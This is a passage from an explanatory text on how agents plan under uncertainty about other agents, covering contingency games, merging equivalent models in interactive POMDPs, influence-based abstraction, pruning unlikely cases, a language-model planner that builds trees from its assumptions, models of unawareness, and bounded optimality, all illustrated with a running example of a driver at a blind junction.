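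A plan covering a few seconds can avoid every collision within that period and still leave the vehicle in a state where a crash is unavoidable. One remedy is to require each branch of the plan to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely.

A short plan can also fail to get the vehicle to its destination. Schweppe and Schmuck's *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) gives the example of a car that avoids every collision but misses its motorway exit because it never changes lanes in time. Schweppe and Schmuck add a second planner that tracks long-term goals and sets up a new contingency game whenever the situation changes.

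### What contingency games leave out

In a contingency game, only the robot is uncertain. The pedestrian knows their own intent and responds to the robot's whole plan for that intent, including the part after the branching time. But a real pedestrian may not know whether the robot has seen them. They might slow down to find out, just as the robot slows down to learn about them, and each could end up waiting for the other. An interactive POMDP can represent uncertainty on both sides, but it is much harder to solve.

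Contingency games also undervalue actions that reveal information. The planner sets the branching time before it chooses a trajectory, so it gives no extra credit to a trajectory that would let it tell the cases apart sooner. This could leave the driver at the junction stuck behind the truck, because Peters and colleagues estimate the branching time from the previous plan. If her previous plan was to stay behind the truck, the planner would estimate that she will never see the other car. Creeping would then seem worth 1, so she would stay there again.

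Zheng and colleagues distinguish passive planners, which treat other people's behaviour as a forecast, from active planners, which account for how the vehicle influences it. An active planner can also consider how its actions affect when it can tell different possibilities apart. A contingency game is only partly active. The car can change how a pedestrian with a given intent moves, but the plan takes the probability of each intent and the branching time as given. Peters and colleagues chose this simplification because computing exactly how actions affect future beliefs is generally too hard.

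Chowdhury and colleagues' planner does account for the benefit of looking first, in problems where the hidden fact is about the surroundings and not another agent. It simulates eight possible futures for each plan and divides them into two groups according to what the agent would observe after the first step or two. The plan must then continue the same way for every future in a group. A plan that visits the switch therefore scores well if the agent would see something there that changes which door it should take.

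In the locked-door problem, this planner reached the goal in time in 71% of attempts, compared with 59% for one that imagined futures in the same way but couldn't branch. With a perfect simulator in place of the learned model, branching raised the success rate from 59% to 87%, so errors in the learned model removed much of the benefit. In four other tasks, where the danger, such as thin ice giving way, came without warning, branching added only 1 to 4 percentage points because the agent had nothing useful to look for.

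## Which possibilities to leave out

A plan that covers several cases can always be extended to cover more. The hidden car might wait with its indicator on or off, and it might pull out at any of a dozen speeds. A bounded agent can't consider every case, but it needs to distinguish two possible actions by the other agent only if the difference could change its own best choice.

Suppose the hidden car has a 60% chance of waiting with its indicator off, a 30% chance of waiting with it on, and a 10% chance of going. If the car waits, proceeding is worth 10 to the driver and stopping is worth 2, whether or not the indicator is on. She can therefore merge the two kinds of waiting into one action with a probability of 90% without changing any expected utility. Going is the least likely of the three actions, but it is the only one she can't leave out, because without it she would proceed instead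 of stopping.

Two actions may call for the same response and still be unsafe to merge. Suppose the car might pull out slowly or fast, and a collision is worth −20 if it is slow and −100 if it is fast. Stopping is best in both cases. But if she merges the two and uses −20 for both, a 10% chance that the car pulls out makes proceeding look worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. If the car always pulls out fast, proceeding is worth −1. She can merge the two speeds safely by giving the merged action their average value, weighted by how likely each speed is.

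### Models that predict the same behaviour

In repeated encounters, an agent also has to limit how many models of the other agent it keeps. In an interactive POMDP, each model splits into one for every observation the other agent might have made. If Ann starts the tiger game with 50 models of Bob, and he may hear either of two growls each turn, she could have 51,200 models after ten turns.

Many of these models are *behaviourally equivalent*, meaning they prescribe the same policy. Doshi, Zeng and Chen, in *Graphical Models for Interactive POMDPs*, give the example of a player with one turn left. If Bob thinks the tiger is less than 10% likely to be behind the right door, he opens that door. Above 90% he opens the left one, and in between he listens. He listens whether he puts the chance at 50% or 70%, so Ann needs only three models to cover every belief he might have.

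*Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Zeng and Doshi, 2014) proves that such merging does not change the solution Ann finds, provided she keeps one model from each group and gives it the group's total probability. Merging reduced the computing time from 5.8 seconds to 0.47 in a four-turn tiger game, and from over five minutes to about one second in a machine maintenance problem with an extra level of nested beliefs. The program ran out of memory on an eight-turn tiger game without merging, but could solve 14 turns with it, though that took two hours.

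But Ann has to solve the models to find out which are equivalent. Zeng and Doshi reduce this work by solving a random selection and skipping any model whose beliefs are close to those of a model already solved. Zeng, Doshi and colleagues' *Utilizing Partial Policies for Identifying Equivalence of Behavioral Models* compares only parts of the policies.

An agent can sometimes ignore differences in behaviour too. *Minimal Mental Models* (Pynadath and Marsella, 2007) simulates a school bully who must predict how a teacher will react if he picks on another child. The teacher has seven possible responses to each of four situations, which gives 2,401 possible policies. The bully starts with 66 models of her, which differ in how much she cares about each of three pupils. Those 66 models produce only four or five different policies, depending on what the bully wants. A bully who cares only about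 hurting his victim doesn't mind punishment, so he can also merge the model of a teacher who would punish him with the model of one who wouldn't. After such merging, between two and four models remain.

The test drops a model if the bully would lose nothing by mistaking it for one already on his list. Each comparison assumes that he is certain of one model, so the test would also merge the slow car with the fast one, since stopping is best against both. The method is therefore safe for an agent that settles on one model, but not always for an agent that averages over several.

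*A Value Equivalence Approach for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams* (Conroy, Zeng and colleagues, 2016) instead compares the expected value of the agent's best policy when its list includes one model or the other. In a five-turn tiger game, this removed more than half of the models that predicted different behaviour. But equal values don't guarantee that the same policy is best for both models. A robot may do equally well with a pedestrian who steps left and one who steps right, provided it passes each on the opposite side. If it merged the two models, it could hit one of the pedestrians.

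### Counting agents instead of naming them

In a crowd, it often matters how many people do something but not which people. *Decision-Theoretic Planning under Anonymity in Agent Populations* (Sonu, Chen and Doshi, 2017) uses the example of police at a large protest, whose response depends on how many protesters are disruptive. If 100 protesters each have three possible actions, there are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ combinations, but only 5,151 if all that matters is the number of protesters taking each action.

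When protesters differ in their aims or abilities, the police can count each type separately. If there are few types, the computation then grows polynomially with the number of people instead of exponentially. The police can also leave out actions that make no difference in the current situation, such as movement between distant sites. Sonu and colleagues exactly solved problems with up to 2,000 agents in under six hours. The largest earlier example they knew of had five agents and didn't use this kind of structure.

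Their program also saves time evaluating the agent's own options by using branch and bound. It quickly calculates upper and lower limits on what each option could be worth, and discards any option whose upper limit is below another's lower limit. A driver who knows that creeping forward is worth 6.4 can ignore a detour worth at most 5 without working out what traffic she would meet on it.

### Keeping only the other agent's influence

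A waiter needs to know how long a dish will take, but not how the cook prepares it. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (Oliehoek, Witwicki and Kaelbling, 2019) develops this idea into *influence-based abstraction*. The agent keeps every variable that directly affects its own rewards or observations, and may drop the others, along with the other agents' histories. It then calculates how what it dropped affects the variables it kept.

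In their main example, two robots search a house for an object such as a remote control. One robot affects the other's task only by finding the object, so each can leave its teammate's position out of its model and track the chance that the teammate finds the object on each turn. Suppose the teammate picks the bedroom or the study with equal probability and stays there, and each search of the right room succeeds 80% of the time. If the object is in the bedroom, the teammate has a 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% chance of finding it on the first turn.

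If that search fails, the teammate is probably in the study. The chance that it is in the bedroom falls to 0.1/0.6, or about 17%, so the teammate's chance of success on the second turn is 13%. The first robot can store the 40% and the 13% and stop tracking which room the teammate is in. It needs a separate number for each turn because the teammate's influence depends on what has already happened.

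Oliehoek and colleagues prove that an exact description of this influence is sufficient for a best response, so the agent can plan in the smaller model and do exactly as well as it would in the full one. The result assumes that the agent knows the full model and that the others' policies are fixed. Calculating the influence can take a lot of work, so the agent may save little unless it can reuse the result. The guarantee also covers only hidden variables. If the agent ignores something it can observe, it will generally do worse.

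### Leaving out things that matter

Lossless methods may still leave too many possibilities, so agents also ignore some that could affect their choice. A simple rule is to ignore every candidate action below some probability. In the crossing example, a 15% threshold removes the crash, which has a probability of 10%, so proceeding looks worth 10 instead of −1. The error of 11 is that 10% probability times the 110-point difference between the crash payoff and the remaining payoff.

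A lower threshold may not help, because the result depends on how finely the driver divides the actions. If she lists ten speeds at which the car might pull out, each with a probability of 1%, a 2% threshold deletes all ten.

She should instead use the break-even point of 7.3% to compare probabilities with stakes. She can ignore the case in which the car goes, but only if its probability is below that limit. If she leaves out several cases, their total probability has to be below the limit. She doesn't need an exact payoff for each, because a worst-case figure is enough to show that leaving them out is safe.

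Pynadath and Marsella also have a lossy method, which depends on stakes but not probability. It drops a model if mistaking it for another would lose less than a chosen amount. Seven of their 66 types of bully could effectively stop modelling the teacher, because using a single model of her would lose them at most 10% of their expected utility. Another type needed four models even with a tolerance of 25%, and dropping one more could lose him up to half his expected utility. At the junction, this method would keep "the car goes" however unlikely it was, because mistaking going for waiting would lose 102. This is cautious, but an agent that kept every conceivable disaster would have to consider a very large number of possibilities.

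Sampling is another way to shorten the list. If the driver imagines ten cases at random, with a 10% chance of the car going in each, she has a 35% chance of never imagining it going. She could instead imagine it going half the time, then weight those cases by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and the waiting cases by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Her estimate would still be right on average, and her chance of missing that possibility would fall to about 0.1%. Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. To use it, she must already suspect which cases are important.

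Doshi and colleagues shorten the list by clustering. They group models of Bob that have similar beliefs, and keep a fixed number of representatives. If a discarded model's beliefs are at most a distance d from those of the nearest model they keep, the error over T turns is at most

(highest reward − lowest reward) × T × d

Rewards in the tiger game range from −100 to 10, a spread of 110. If the probability of each door is off by one percentage point, d is 0.02, and the error bound over three turns is 110 × 3 × 0.02 = 6.6, which is large compared with the prize of 10.

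The bound also limits what Bob would lose by following the other model's policy, when it should limit Ann's loss, which could be larger. For example, when Bob is exactly 90% sure where the tiger is, listening and opening a door are both worth −1 to him on that turn, so confusing the two makes no difference to him. But if he opens a door, the tiger may move, and everything Ann has heard becomes useless.

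Zeng and Doshi tried an even coarser grouping, which merges all models that prescribe the same next action. Ann then never has more groups than Bob has actions, but she may expect sequences of actions that none of the original models would produce. They tested this by simulating a drone chasing a fugitive across a 5×5 grid. For a six-step plan, the coarser grouping cut computing time from ten minutes to about two, but the drone earned only about 62% as much reward as with their more careful approximation.

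### Turning a language model's assumptions into a tree

People and language models often leave possibilities out without noticing, by assuming something and planning as if it were true. Seo, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *From Assumptions to Actions*, try to make such assumptions explicit. They study simulated household tasks in which two agents gather objects from several rooms, and each sees only what is nearby. Their method, PCE, uses a language model in three stages:

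1. The planner considers the available actions and writes out its reasoning.
2. The composer finds the assumptions in that reasoning and arranges them as a tree of true-or-false questions, at most three deep. It starts with those most likely to affect the choice, and can add new ones. Each path through the tree ends in an action, which may be a message to the partner.
3. The evaluator scores each path. It multiplies the probability that the path's assumptions are true by how much the action would then help, and subtracts the cost of moving or sending a message.

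For example, the first question might be whether the missing food is in the living room. If it is, the agent should go there. If not, the next question is whether its partner, Bob, has already found out where the food is, in which case the agent should ask him.

With GPT-4o mini as the language model, PCE's agents finished one set of tasks in an average of 42.8 steps, compared with 46.8 for the best of four earlier methods. They also sent 1.7 messages per task instead of 6. In a longer task they delivered 87.5% of the objects, compared with 81.3% for the best earlier method. PCE also came first with two other language models. Removing either the tree or the evaluator's scores added about four steps to the first set of tasks. Twelve people who worked with the agent rated it above both a version that never sent messages and one that sent a message before every physical action.

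The first set had only ten tasks. All the language models were small by current standards, so a much stronger model might benefit less from the tree.

The scoring formula would be dangerous at the junction. If an assumption is false, the formula counts the action's benefit as zero, even if the action would do harm. "The car waits, so proceed" would score 0.9 if the benefit of proceeding were 1, while "the car goes, so stop" could score at most 0.1. The formula also scores each path separately, so it adds nothing to the score of an action that is fairly good in every case, such as creeping forward. These flaws matter less in a household search, where a wrong guess usually wastes only a short walk.

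### Actions the agent has not thought of

A shortened list still starts from possibilities that someone has thought of. The driver may never have considered, for example, that the hidden car might reverse. She can't give this a probability, because her probability distribution covers only the possibilities on her list, and asking how likely it is would add it to the list. This is different from giving it a probability of zero, which would mean that she had considered it and would bet against it at any odds.

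Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved in 1998 that the standard model of knowledge can't represent this kind of unawareness in any interesting way. From the mid-2000s, several game theorists developed models that can. Yossi Feinberg describes a game through each player's view of it, including what each thinks the others' views are. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo use several game trees and specify which one each player believes is being played at each point. In their version of equilibrium, each player's policy is a best response within the game that player believes is being played.

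These models let an agent use one list of actions for its own choice and a shorter one to predict another agent's. Suppose both drivers have the same payoffs, but the first driver can also avoid the junction by taking a back street, which is worth 5 to her. The hidden driver has never heard of the back street. He thinks there is a 20% chance she will proceed, so he waits. If she knows how he sees the situation, she can predict that he will wait, proceed, and get 10. If he learned about the back street, he might expect her to take it, and so proceed.

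Players can also discover new actions during a game. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper argue that equilibrium makes little sense in such games, because players can't already have correct beliefs about a game they have just discovered. They instead use a form of rationalizability in which players look for a rational explanation of each surprising move.

These models require an analyst who knows the full game, and an unaware player can't use them to work out what is missing. Halpern and Rêgo do allow a player to suspect that another has some unknown move, and to guess what it might lead to. Philosophers of science have a similar idea, which is to give some probability to a *catch-all hypothesis*, "something else".

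A catch-all stops the agent from treating its list as complete. Suppose the driver thinks the hidden car has a 5% chance of going, which makes proceeding worth 4.5. She sets aside 3% for anything not on her list and reduces the other probabilities in proportion. If the unlisted event is as harmless as the car waiting, proceeding is worth about 4.7. If it is as bad as a crash, proceeding is worth about 1.4, and she should stop. Her choice therefore depends on the payoff of an event she can't describe.

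She can't easily update the catch-all either, because she doesn't know how likely engine noise would be if the car were doing something else. The philosopher Wesley Salmon suggested comparing only the listed hypotheses with one another, so that the catch-all cancels out. She can then judge which listed action is more likely, but her choice depends on the size of the risk she has left out.

An agent can use experience to estimate the chance that the next behaviour it observes will be of a new kind. Under a rule developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good, this chance is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of observations. If five kinds of behaviour each appeared once in 1,000 encounters, the chance of a new kind in the next encounter is about 0.5%. Past surprises may also suggest how harmful new ones are likely to be. The rule is reliable only if future encounters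 resemble past ones, which is unsafe to assume against an opponent who is looking for moves that the agent hasn't considered.

An agent can also prepare for surprises without giving them a probability. The driver could creep forward and brake if she sees anything she doesn't recognise. If she discovers a new action, she has to revise her beliefs. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that an agent should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. If she gives reversing 4%, her 90–10 split between waiting and going becomes 86.4% and 9.6%. This is reasonable unless the discovery is also evidence about the old actions, as when the car's reversing lights show that its driver has already changed his mind.

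### The cost of deciding what to consider

Thinking takes time, so an agent should consider another possibility only if doing so is likely to improve its choice enough to justify that time. Suppose the driver roughly estimates a 5% chance that the hidden car goes, and she expects a more careful calculation to give either 2% or 8%, with equal probability. At 2% she would proceed, which is worth 7.8, and at 8% she would stop, which is worth 2. The calculation would therefore raise her expected value from 4.5 to 4.9, a gain of 0.4. The calculation, like listening for an engine, would be worth nothing if no result could change her choice.

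I. J. Good used the term "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility after allowing for the cost of thinking. But deciding whether to make a calculation also takes thought, and so does deciding whether to think about that, so an agent that has to justify each step before taking it can never start.

The possible benefit limits this regress. If the driver's calculation is worth 0.4 and takes time worth 0.1, she can gain at most 0.3 by thinking about whether to do it. If each further round of thinking takes time worth 0.05, six rounds use up the whole gain. However, she has to estimate these numbers before she can use them to decide when to stop. Lipman showed in 1991 that under some conditions the sequence of questions converges, so one can describe the agent as solving a single problem that already includes how to decide. His result doesn't give a bounded agent a procedure for finding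 the solution.

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided the regress in 1995 by evaluating whole programs instead of individual decisions. In their theory of *bounded optimality*, the best program is the one that achieves the highest expected utility on a given machine in a given range of environments, counting the time it spends thinking. The program can contain a fixed rule, such as "consider the three most likely actions and the most dangerous one", which the agent follows without having to justify it before each decision.

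A designer can test a rule against others, and people can learn such rules from experience, so the choice of rule isn't arbitrary. But the designer has limited time too, and must choose which rules to test and in which environments. A rule that works well on quiet roads, where hidden cars nearly always wait, may leave out the wrong cases in a city.
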